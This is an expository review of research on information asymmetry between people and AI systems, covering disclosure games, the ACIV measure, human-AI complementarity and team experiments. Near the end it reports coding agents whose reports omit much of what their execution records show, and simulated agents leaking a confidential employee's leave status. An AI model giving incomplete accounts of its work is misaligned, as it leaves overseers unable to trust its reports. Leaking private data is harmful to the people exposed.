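Now she has an AI that always does what is best for her once it has seen the state. If she is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. If she is weak, silence doesn't protect her. The attacker knows that the AI would have proved her strength if it could, so he takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. Her expected payoff is ½ × 3 + ½ × (−10) = −3.5.

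The attacker reasons like the supervisor who rejects every routine change that comes without proof. That reasoning protected the supervisor from an agent that wanted credit for every merge, and here it raises the attacker's payoff from 1.5 to 2.5. If the AI couldn't prove anything, it would call weak defenders strong too, the attacker would ignore it, and the defender's payoff would return to 2.

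Committing to silence would also restore the defender's payoff of 2. A partial commitment does slightly better, though this calculation is not in the paper. If the AI commits to proving strength for only a random 60 per cent of strong defenders, two in seven of the defenders it says nothing about are strong. That is enough to make a minor attack the attacker's best choice against them, and the defender's average payoff is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.3. However, the attacker has to believe the commitment, and the AI has an incentive to break it whenever it is supposed to stay silent about a strong defender.

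Another option is to find out who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues mention that companies already limit early access to some of their most capable models to approved users, and that a chatbot could ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easy to answer. An attacker can invent answers, so the questions work only if the AI can check the answers or if inventing them takes more effort than the advice is worth.

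### When each person has an AI agent

An AI can change a conflict between people even if it talks only to its own user. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) proposes a model of a game in which each player has an AI agent that may know things about the state of the world that she doesn't. She can consult the AI before she acts, but it can't act for her. The AI's payoff depends on the state and the record of their conversation, not on what she does afterwards. This is meant to reflect that developers judge chatbots by how helpful an answer seems when the user gets it.

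An AI with this kind of payoff can be useless even if everything it says is true. In one example, a user can buy a product with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The product is worth 2 to her if both are good and −1 otherwise, and not buying is worth 0. The AI knows both features but can report only one. Its payoff is the improvement she could expect from her decision if she took the report at face value.

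A report of a good feature looks useful because it appears to raise the chance that both features are good to ½ and the value of buying to ½. The AI therefore reports a good feature whenever there is one. A user who understands this learns from such a report only that the features are not both bad. Buying is then worth ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0, so the advice is worth nothing to her. Advice from an AI that always reported the first feature would be worth ¼ to her, and advice from one that reported a bad feature whenever there was one would be worth ½.

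Users may also try to steer their own AI by exaggerating, much as the managers did with each other. In another example, the AI is reluctant to write funny emails, and a user who wants one exaggerates her taste for humour. This works if the only alternative is a purely professional email. But if the AI could also have written a fully professional and fairly funny email, which she would have liked best, exaggerating gets her an email that is mediocre on both counts.

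The last example is a game between a professor and an employer, in which an AI does harm just by saving effort. The professor writes a recommendation letter for a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical, and only the professor knows which. A strong letter takes effort worth 4 to her, and a weak one takes none. She gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

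In the equilibrium with informative letters, she writes strong letters for all the strong students and half of the typical ones. Two thirds of the students with strong letters are then strong, so the employer is indifferent about hiring them. It hires two thirds of them, which makes her indifferent about writing a strong letter for a typical student, since 6 × ⅔ = 4. Her expected payoff is ½ × (10 × ⅔ − 4) = 4/3.

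Now an AI cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1. The employer can then hire only one in six students with strong letters, because otherwise the professor would write them for everyone. Her payoff falls to ½ × (10/6 − 1) = 1/3, and a strong student's chance of being hired falls from two in three to one in six. The employer gains nothing, because it is still indifferent about hiring. The professor would be better off if she could commit to not using the AI, but the employer sees only the letter. If she could prove she had written it without help, the equilibrium in which she gets 4/3 would be possible again.

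## Measuring the AI's useful knowledge from records of decisions

The calculations so far used a payoff table and known probabilities. A hospital or a software company rarely knows the probabilities, but it may have records of past cases that show what its staff decided, what the AI predicted and how each case turned out. It can use these records to estimate how much information the AI has that its staff don't already use.

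Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether a patient has a condition that half of all patients have. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the condition is present. If the AI's mistakes have nothing to do with the doctor's, two matching judgements are right with probability

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94

If the AI copies the doctor, two matching judgements are right only 80 per cent of the time. The AI's accuracy and the doctor's are the same in both cases, so to tell the cases apart the hospital needs both judgements for the same patients to see how often they match.

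Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, without joint information, no strategy for combining two sets of calibrated predictions is reliable unless it amounts to not combining them. The exception is when one member is certain, because the other can then safely defer.

### What the AI adds to people's decisions

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the agent-complementary information value, or ACIV. Let V be a signal, such as the AI's prediction, and let D be the human's decisions. R is the highest expected payoff that a rational decision-maker could get from seeing only what stands in the brackets. Then

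ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

The earlier calculations started from what the human had observed. Records don't contain her observations, so ACIV uses her decisions instead. Any information she used should show up as variation in those decisions. R(D) is the payoff from interpreting her decisions as well as possible, which may be higher than the payoff she got. For example, a doctor who was wrong every time would have perfectly informative decisions, because anyone could reverse them.

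In the example, let the payoff be 1 minus the squared error, where the error is the gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 if not). With the doctor's judgement alone, the best probability to state is 0.8 or 0.2, and the expected squared error is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160

With an independent AI signal, the judgements match 68 per cent of the time, and the best probability is then 0.94 or 0.06. Otherwise they cancel out, and the best probability is 0.5. A correct probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), so the total is

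0.68 × 0.94 × 0.06 + 0.32 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.118

The ACIV is therefore 0.042 for the independent AI and 0 for the copying AI. The figures for this doctor and her AI were all calculated for this report, not taken from a paper.

With real data, Guo and colleagues estimate ACIV in four steps:

1. Train a statistical model to predict the outcome from the human's decision alone.
2. Train another to predict it from the human's decision and the AI's signal together.
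3. For each case, find the action with the highest expected payoff according to each model.
4. Work out what each action would have paid given the actual outcome, subtract one from the other, and average over all cases.

The record must contain the human's decision, the AI's signal and the outcome for every case, and someone has to choose a payoff function. The human must have decided before she saw the AI's signal, or her decision will already contain some of the AI's information. Outcomes can be the hardest to get. In the login example, nobody finds out whether a change the supervisor rejected would have broken anything.

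The same method can measure what people add to an AI. Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the truth. Every model had information that the reports lacked, amounting to at least 20 per cent of all the information available, and the reports added something to every model. But a rule-based tool had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". The calculation ignores anything else the radiologist wrote, so she may also have known some of what it counts as the AI's alone.

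### Whether more information leads to better decisions

A high ACIV means that better decisions are possible, not that people will make them. Guo and colleagues compared the measure with actual improvements in an existing dataset, in which 1,088 people made 34,783 predictions on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The participants stated their confidence, saw the AI's confidence and could then revise their own. The table gives squared errors:

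| Task | ACIV of the AI | Error before advice | Error after advice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 |

They conclude that ACIV predicts the improvement across these tasks. Four tasks are weak evidence, and one pair is in the wrong order. The AI had more to add on Census than on Cities, but on Census it reduced people's errors less than half as much. The reductions are only 12 to 37 per cent of the ACIV, though that comparison is rough because ACIV starts from the best possible use of people's first answers, and some of those answers were poor. On Art, people did hardly better than they would have by always answering "50 per cent", which gives an error of 0.25.

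Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Everyone saw six features of each house, but two had meaningless names and rescaled values, so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four people could understand. Both were off by about 14 per cent on average, but the six-feature AI had an ACIV of 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the four-feature AI.

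Some participants also saw a standard explanation, which shows how much each feature raised or lowered the AI's prediction. For others, the display also highlighted the features through which the AI added information that people's own guesses lacked. The average error fell by the following number of percentage points:

| | No explanation | Standard explanation | Standard plus highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
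| Six-feature AI | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-feature AI | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Over all three displays, the six-feature AI was ahead 6.24 to 5.96, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). The six-feature AI helped more than the other AI only when participants saw the highlighting. So ACIV alone was not enough to identify the better assistant, though it was useful for designing a better display. The researchers built the gap in people's knowledge into the task and call the experiment a proof of concept.

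People can also fail to use information they have been shown. In another dataset that Guo and colleagues analysed, 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. People's own judgements contained about 15 per cent of the available information value, and the AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent. After people saw the AI's predictions, their revised judgements contained only about 30 per cent.

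### How ACIV can mislead

Small samples make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the doctor's AI is independent, with an ACIV of 0.042. With 100 patients, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±0.036, even if the hospital already knows the right probabilities to state. With 1,000 patients, it falls to ±0.011. If the hospital also has to fit the probabilities, a flexible model may pick up chance patterns, so the hospital needs to test it on cases not used in training.

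The estimate depends on the choice of model even with thousands of cases. For the X-ray data, Guo and colleagues estimated the information value of the images with three standard methods and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108. They prove that poor calibration can make the estimate too low by at most twice the average calibration error times the range of payoffs. For the best-calibrated method, this limit is 2 × 0.026 × 1 = 0.052, about half of that method's estimate.

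A badly chosen payoff function can make a useful AI look worthless. Suppose the hospital counts only whether the doctor's final yes-or-no diagnosis is right. The independent AI then has an ACIV of 0, because the doctor keeps her diagnosis when the AI agrees, and both diagnoses are equally likely when it disagrees. But if she should give a risky treatment only when she is at least 90 per cent sure, the AI is valuable, because she can reach 94 per cent only when it agrees with her.

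When the right payoff function is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing AIs at every such threshold. An AI that does better at all of them is better for every payoff function, as in Blackwell's ordering. In the X-ray study, one of the five models did better than each of the others at every threshold.

Finally, the estimate describes people as they were when they made the decisions. If they examine patients less carefully once an AI is there to help, like the employee in Athey and colleagues' model who cuts his effort, the old records overstate what they know when working with the AI. New records can understate the AI's ACIV if they contain only decisions that people made after seeing its advice. If a doctor follows the AI faithfully, its ACIV will look close to zero because her decisions already contain its information.

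### Splitting the effect into information and distortion

ACIV assumes the best possible use of the AI's signal. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, add what people actually do with it. For squared error and some related measures, they prove that

reduction in error = value of the new information − distortion

The new information is worth what an ideal decision-maker would gain by adding the AI's signal to what the human knows. This gain equals the ACIV if the human's decisions reveal everything she knows. The distortion measures how far her answers are from the best ones she could give using both her own signal and the AI's. With squared error, it is the average squared distance between the two sets of answers.

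One common cause of distortion is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Suppose the AI copies the doctor, but she takes its agreement as independent confirmation. She states a probability of 0.94 when the correct figure is 0.80, and her expected error is

0.8 × 0.06² + 0.2 × 0.94² ≈ 0.180

The new information is worth 0 and the distortion is (0.94 − 0.80)² ≈ 0.020, so the advice raises her error from 0.160 to 0.180, even though the AI is right 80 per cent of the time.

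Between these extremes, suppose the AI copies her judgement in some cases and judges independently in the rest, and she can't tell which. If she always treats it as independent, the results are:

| Share of cases copied | Value of new information | Distortion | Her error with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.042 | 0 | 0.118 |
| 50% | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.149 |
| 75% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.164 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

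The decision-maker does better without the AI if it copies her more than 68 per cent of the time. When it copies her 75 per cent of the time, it still provides some information she lacks, so its ACIV is positive even though she would do better without it. A positive ACIV therefore doesn't guarantee that giving people the AI will help them.

The split can also mislead because it starts from a person who makes the best use of her own information. Real people may give badly calibrated answers. An AI could then improve their results by making extreme answers more moderate, without telling them anything new about the case, and the formula would understate how much it helped.

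### Informational overlap and the four regimes

Amin and colleagues use the split to predict when an AI helps. In their model, there are many small, equally reliable clues about an unknown quantity. The human and the AI each see some of the clues and average them. Informational overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. If the AI bases a diagnosis on ten test results and the doctor has seen six of them, λ is 0.6.

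The model distinguishes four regimes:

- Augmentation: the human does better with the AI than without it.
- Impairment: she does worse with it.
- Complementarity: with the AI, she does better than either she or the AI would do alone.
- Automation: the AI does best alone.

These can overlap, since a human may gain from an AI that would do better still without her.

To find the boundaries, measure knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let P be the combined precision of the human's own clues and what everyone knows beforehand, and let A be the precision of the AI's clues. Her expected squared error alone is 1/P. If she neglects the correlation, her error with the AI is

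1/(P + A) + 2λA/(P + A)²

where the first term would be the whole error if the AI's clues were all new to her. Comparing this with 1/P shows that the AI helps her exactly when

A > P(2λ − 1)

If less than half of the AI's information is old news to her, even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, the AI has to be good enough to make up for the double counting. Take λ = 0.6 and let the human's clues and the common knowledge each have a precision of 1, so that P = 2. Amin and colleagues' formulas then give these errors:

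| Precision of the AI's clues | Human alone | Human with AI | AI alone | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 | Impairment |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 | Complementarity |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 | Automation |

The AI starts to help at a precision of 0.4, and above about 1.21 it does best deciding alone. With these values for the human, complementarity is impossible if the overlap is above 0.75. In that case, it is best to let whichever of the two is more precise decide alone.

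Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves, unless people learn to use it better. A person who combined the clues perfectly would always do at least as well as the AI. The conclusion also assumes that the AI can become precise enough, but in their model its precision is limited by the clues it has access to. If the doctor learns a lot from examining patients and the AI has only their files, the AI may never become precise enough to do better without her.

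Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays about the same from one generation of AI to the next, because a better AI draws more clues from the same pool. This stops being true if the AI gains new sources, such as a camera in the examination room, or if the doctor changes what she pays attention to. Their argument also treats clues as interchangeable, which makes overlap hard to measure in practice, and they don't estimate it for any real task.

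### When a team can beat its better member

A team that chooses between two answers can't be right if both are wrong. This limits what any combination of a human and an AI can achieve without further discussion. If each is wrong with probability e and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, then both are wrong with probability

e² + ρe(1 − e)

The table applies this to two members who are each right 80 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the team has to pick one of the answers, and its accuracy depends on how often it picks the right one:

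| Error correlation | Both wrong | Team's accuracy if it picks right half the time | Three quarters of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 80% | 80.8% | 81.6% |

Error correlation therefore limits how well the team can perform. The team gets closer to that limit when its members can tell when they are right, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. If confidence is unrelated to who is right, the team gains nothing even when its members' errors are completely independent.

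*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested this with 110 people who watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Each of four groups had an AI that was right 66 per cent of the time, but the AIs differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measured this by the probability that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one. When that probability was 50 per cent, people's accuracy after advice was 67 per cent, about the same as the AI's own. When it was 99 per cent, their accuracy was 78 per cent.

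A fifth group also reached 78 per cent, with an AI that was right only 55 per cent of the time but whose confidence almost always indicated whether it was right. People alone were also right about 55 per cent of the time. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, and they learned the correct answer after every trial, which gave them an unusually good chance to work out what the AI's confidence meant.

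Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that there is an exact limit on error correlation above which no rule that uses only the two members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. For two equally accurate members who do little better than chance, this limit roughly equals their accuracy. In image recognition data, teams below the predicted limit gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while teams above it gained 0.3, which was not distinguishable from zero.

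The general pattern is more believable than the exact limit the formula gives. Guo, Wu and Yiu only sketch their proofs, and they apply the limit to members who are right 80 per cent of the time, although they derived it for members near chance. That limit would rule out any gain at an error correlation of 0.9, but the table shows a gain of 1.6 points for members who always know which of them is right. They also state that nearly perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, whereas their formula implies that the limit rises with accuracy.

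Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask for less. They want a guarantee that the human does better with the AI than alone, even if the AI alone would do better still. The human in their model can compare the AI's predictions with her own, but she doesn't know how closely the AI's follow the truth. With normally distributed errors, some rule that gives weight to the AI is certain to reduce her squared error exactly when

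γ < δ × n

Here δ is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's predictions and the truth, γ is the highest between the AI's errors and her own, and n is the share of the variance in her predictions that is noise. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. Otherwise, better experts need an AI whose mistakes are less like their own. If half the variance in a forecaster's predictions is noise, γ has to be below half of δ, but if only a tenth is noise, γ has to be below a tenth of δ.

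Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 models. It was 0.963 on questions about future events and 0.216 on the results of social science experiments. They also tried prompts that asked the model to reason differently from people. The correlation became negative for only one combination of prompt and task. In that case, the best cautious mix of the human and AI forecasts had a squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for people's recalibrated forecasts alone.

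Such correlations can make two forecasters look more alike than they are. If error means the forecast minus the outcome, the doctor and her independent AI have an error correlation of 0.64, even though neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. Both state 0.8 or 0.2 instead of 1 or 0, so both forecasts are too low for every patient who has the condition and too high for every patient who doesn't. A hospital that wants to know whether its AI repeats its doctors' mistakes should calculate the error correlation separately for patients with and without the condition. In this example, it is zero in each group.

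## What experiments with human-AI teams have found

In an experiment, the researcher controls what the people and the AI know, whereas records of past decisions reflect whatever they happened to know. If one group gets a fact and a similar group doesn't, the difference in their results shows what that fact is worth to real people, given the mistakes they make. Most of these experiments give the extra fact to the human.

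### A photograph that only the human can see

Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, asked people to estimate the prices of 15 Californian houses with help from an AI. The AI had learned from about 12,000 other houses and based its estimates on each house's street, city, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group of participants saw the same five facts. The other group also saw a photograph of the house, and the researchers stressed that the AI had not seen it.

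For each house, participants first gave their own estimate. They then saw the AI's estimate, with a range to show how uncertain it was, and adjusted it to get a final answer. After removing outliers and people who had entered impossibly high prices, the researchers had data from 101 of their 120 recruits. The average errors were:

| | Five facts | Five facts and photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
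| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with the photograph achieved complementary team performance, since their final answers were better than both their own first estimates and the AI's. People without it beat the AI by only $2,985, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The photograph reduced the error of people working alone by $50,772, but that of people working with the AI by only $12,086. As in the login example, one member's knowledge was worth less when the other's was also available. Presumably the AI had already inferred from the address some of what a photograph shows, such as how expensive the neighbourhood is.

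*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same 101-person experiment in more detail, so it is not a replication of the earlier finding. It distinguishes two reasons why a team might beat its better member. The members may have different information, or they may differ in how well they process the same information.

It also measures how much a team could gain by always picking the more accurate of the two estimates. The photograph raised this potential gain from $42,995 to $61,970 per house. People with the photograph gained $15,071 over the AI, about a quarter of the potential gain. They gained $27,860 by moving towards their own estimate when it was the closer one, but lost $12,789 overall through their other adjustments, for example by changing AI estimates that were already better than theirs. Nobody could have gained the full amount,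 because a person can't know in advance which estimate is closer.

In a second experiment, the human and the AI had the same information but different abilities. The 144 participants sorted 15 distorted pictures into categories such as "dog" or "car". Working alone, they got about 30 per cent wrong. Each participant also worked with one of two AIs. Both AIs got four of the 15 pictures wrong, but the researchers had trained one, the complementary AI, to do well on pictures that people find hard. Participants got 24.7 per cent wrong with the ordinary AI and 14.6 per cent wrong with the complementary one.

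With the complementary AI, people achieved 89 per cent of the gain available from picking the better answer, compared with 45 per cent for the houses with photographs. Neither figure counts the losses from other changes. One possible reason for the difference is that a label is easier to check than a price. If the AI's label for a blurred picture is "dog", a person can look again and decide whether the shape fits.

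### Averaging when people should adjust

People with private information often combine it with an AI's prediction in the wrong way. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. The shop's manager is worse at reading past sales and would have forecast 80 for each from them. But she knows that a school has ordered 40 extra units of the second product, so her forecasts are 80 and 120. The shop then sells 100 and 140.

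If she averages her forecasts with the algorithm's, she gets 90 and 110, which are wrong by 10 and 30. Other weights don't reduce the total error, because if she gives her own forecast a weight of w, between 0 and 1, the errors are 20w and 40 − 20w, which always add up to 40. She should instead leave the algorithm's first forecast alone and add 40 to its second, because the order is the only thing she knows that the algorithm doesn't. Both forecasts would then be right.

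*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes a bias called naive advice weighting, in which people take a weighted average of their own prediction and an algorithm's. They use the same weights every time, whether or not they have valuable private information. They therefore follow the algorithm too closely when they know something it doesn't, and not closely enough when they don't. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They showed this bias, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

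A second experiment showed participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and this reduced their error by 25 per cent. With this information, the manager in the example could see that the algorithm had no data on the school's order. In terms of Amin and colleagues' model, she would know how much of the AI's information overlaps with her own. A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced their error by 34 per cent.

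A company can also change what it asks people for. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much their private information should change the algorithm's forecast. The second question leads to more accurate predictions, because people make random errors when they process data that the algorithm handles better. The advantage shrinks if people also make random errors in judging their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported both claims. Another option is to have a statistical model, rather than people, weigh the human and AI predictions. Liu and Steyvers propose such a model in *Combining Human and AI Strengths in Object Counting under Information Asymmetry*, for a task in which people and an AI count objects using different types of information. The model combines their predictions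 according to the quality of the information behind each.

Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Information about the patient's context improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not always.

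### Trust in an AI that knows less

Hospitals have to predict how long each operation will take so they can plan their operating rooms. Doctors often know things about a patient that an AI doesn't. *Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* reports an experiment on this task with healthcare professionals. In some conditions they had the same information as the AI, and in others they had more. Some saw only the AI's predictions, and others also saw explanations.

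Participants trusted the AI less when it had less information than they did, which is reasonable. Explanations raised their trust whether or not the AI had less information, but the extra trust did not consistently make their forecasts more accurate.

The product-demand experiments may explain the difference. An explanation is useful if it shows a doctor when the AI lacks relevant information, because she can then rely on the AI in other cases. If it only raises her overall trust in the AI, she will also follow it more closely when she knows better. A hospital should therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps doctors decide when to override the AI, not by how much they say they trust it.

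### Hidden profiles

In the experiments so far, one person combines two sources of information. Psychologists use the hidden-profile task to study larger teams. In this task, the best choice is clear only when members pool facts they hold separately.

Suppose three people have to choose between two candidates, Ann and Ben. Ben has five strengths, and everyone knows all of them. Ann has six, but each person knows only two, with no overlap. Each person therefore sees Ben ahead by five to two, and if they voted at the start, they would all choose the wrong candidate. If two of them pool what they know, Ben still leads by five to four. Ann comes out ahead, by six to five, only when all three share everything.

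The members want the same outcome and can talk as much as they like, so in theory they should share everything, but real teams often don't. They tend to negotiate from their first preferences, and they spend more time on facts everyone already knows. They also trust a fact more if someone else can confirm it.

Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, used data from 145 people in 29 teams of five who investigated a fictional art theft. There were six clues to the culprit, who was one of five suspects. Every member had the same first clue and one of the other five, and they had five minutes to exchange text messages. Some could write to only part of the team. Westby and Riedl then built a statistical model that followed each person's clues and messages and worked out the most likely culprit:

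| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model with only the person's own clues | 48.8% |
| The people themselves | 66.2% |
| Model with the person's clues and messages | 77.2% |
| The same model, with simulated interventions | 82.1% |

Talking helped people a lot, but they could have given better answers using the messages they had already seen. They gave too little weight to ambiguous information and to what their teammates told them. The model's accuracy of 77.2 per cent is somewhat inflated, because Westby and Riedl chose its settings to maximise accuracy on these same data.

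The last row comes from a simulation of an AI that intervenes in the discussion, based on the idea that an AI can estimate what each member believes and notice when one knows something that another needs. Random interventions had less effect, with 79.0 per cent correct. No real team received these interventions, so the simulation doesn't show how people would respond to them.

### An AI as a member of the team

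In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) put a real chatbot into a hidden-profile task. The participants were 215 students in 81 teams, and each team had to choose the best of several candidates for an airline pilot job. Participants had ten minutes to memorise their information and then up to 30 minutes to discuss it face to face. They knew that each of them had some unique information and that one candidate was the best. If the team chose correctly, everyone on it earned an extra €3, so the members had a common payoff.

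The researchers compared three arrangements:

- 25 teams of three people, without an AI.
- 28 teams of three people and a fully informed AI, which had all the facts that the three held between them.
- 28 teams of two people and a partly informed AI, which took the third person's place and had only that person's facts.

The AI was based on ChatGPT, and team members typed to it on a laptop. They had to work out for themselves how much it knew.

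Teams with the fully informed AI chose the right candidate more often than teams without an AI, but teams with the partly informed AI did not. They mistrusted it, were critical of it and made poor use of the information it gave them.

This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to benefit from an AI's private knowledge. The fully informed AI had no private knowledge, because at least one person on the team also knew each of its facts. It helped by bringing those facts together. The partly informed AI had facts that nobody else knew and that the team needed to solve the task.

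The need for confirmation may explain the difference. When a fully informed AI mentions one of Ann's strengths, a teammate can confirm it, but a strength that only a partly informed AI has in its notes may look invented. In the Ann and Ben example, suppose the AI has the third person's two facts about Ann, and the other members believe each with probability q. They then credit Ann with 4 + 2q strengths on average, so they choose her only if q is above one half. Some suspicion is sensible because chatbots do invent facts, but too much of it leads the team to the wrong choice here.

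The experiment has several limits. Teams with the partly informed AI had one person fewer, which may have affected their discussions regardless of the AI, although the researchers tried to correct for this. The groups compared had only 25 and 28 teams. If success rates are near 50 per cent, the difference between the groups' rates has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Members might also trust the AI's unique facts more if they knew from the start exactly what it had read.

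### Choosing between hints and actions in Hanabi

The pilot-selection teams give up little by talking, but in the cooperative card game Hanabi, hints are limited and each one uses up a turn. Players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build five coloured piles, each in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. In the version that researchers use, the third mistake ends the game with a score of 0.

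A good hint can convey much more than its literal meaning. Suppose the red 1 is on the table, and an AI tells its partner that one of her cards is red. Of the nine other red cards, only the two red 2s are playable. If she takes the hint literally and has no other information, her card has a 2/9 chance, or about 22 per cent, of being playable, so she should hold on to it. But if both players know that the AI gives this kind of hint only about playable cards, she knows the card is a red 2 and can play it. A warehouse operator reasons the same way when they know that the robot asks for review only when the bracket is broken.

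Under a different convention, such a hint could just as well mean "discard this card". AI systems that train by playing with copies of themselves develop their own conventions and can reach an average score of 24.61. The same hints can be useless or harmful with a partner who has learned other conventions.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of how well an AI plays the card game Hanabi with humanlike partners it has not trained with. Games with real people are slow and expensive, so the partners are models of human players. The researchers trained these models to imitate people in more than 147,000 games from an online Hanabi site, then improved their play with further training that penalised departures from the human style. Each AI tested plays 1,000 games with these models. Its developers may study 3,079 of the human games.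 People scored an average of 23.37 in the two-player games in that set.

Dizdarević and colleagues tested several existing methods, including an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that they still have significant difficulty playing with humanlike partners. Lack of skill can't be the whole problem, since people play well with each other and some AIs play almost perfectly with copies of themselves. Teammates also need a shared understanding of what a hint means.

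The human games suggest that people can learn to treat a partner's move as evidence of what the partner knows. But the players on this site follow a published collection of conventions, and many are very good. None of the released games scored below 13, even though a third mistake would have reduced the score to 0. People who start using an AI assistant at work have no such conventions. The models of human players also react to unexpected moves within a game but don't change their habits between games, whereas a person might get used to an AI's style after a few evenings.

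### Whether language models share what others need

In the house-price experiment, the AI always gave its estimate, but a language model working as an agent has to decide what to mention and to whom. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 160 simulated workplace situations, each with three to five AI agents and no people. Each agent has facts it may tell everyone, facts it may share only in private messages and facts it must keep secret.

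In one situation, a manager, a human resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs. The manager has to find the earliest lawful date. The human resources agent knows the policy, but it also knows that a particular employee is on protected leave, which is confidential. In a sample conversation, the manager mistakenly asks the finance agent about the policy, and the human resources agent names the employee in front of everyone.

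The researchers tested six language models with several types of prompt. They scored how well the agents shared what they should, asked for what they needed, kept secrets and got the information quickly. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 62 per cent. This score is the geometric mean of the four measures, not the percentage of necessary facts that GPT-5 shared. An agent that scored 90 per cent on three measures and 20 per cent on the fourth would also get 62 per cent.

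All six models were poor at seeking information, even though every agent had a list of which roles were likely to know about which subjects. Agents tended to exchange most of their knowledge within four rounds or not at all. Prompting a model to consider what the others knew and believed helped in most cases. One such prompt cut GPT-4o's rate of serious privacy violations from 9.9 to 2.7 per cent and raised its overall score from 15 to 40 per cent.

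Another language model, GPT-5.2, did the scoring. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions and found 94.7 per cent correct. In each simulation, all the agents were copies of the same model, so the results don't show how an agent would deal with a person who asks vague questions or forgets to ask. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

The closest evidence on reports to people comes from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, in which agents' reports left out much of what their execution records contained. Both studies cast doubt on the assumption that an AI will tell the human everything useful if it can. When its messages are incomplete, an AI that always defers to the human can lower the team's payoff.

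### When the AI has the missing fact

Few of these experiments gave an AI private knowledge and then observed what a person did with it. In the house-price, surgery and product-demand studies, the human had the private information. In Emmons and colleagues' product-choice game, the AI had private knowledge, but the shoppers were simulated. In the Hanabi test, both sides had private knowledge, but a model played the human's part.

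That leaves two experiments with real people, Zercher and colleagues' task with the partly informed AI and Guo and colleagues' house-price experiment. One AI in the house-price experiment used two features that people couldn't interpret. With that AI, people's errors fell most when the display highlighted where its extra information mattered. Both results suggest that people make good use of an AI's knowledge only if they recognise which part of it is new to them and have a reason to believe it.

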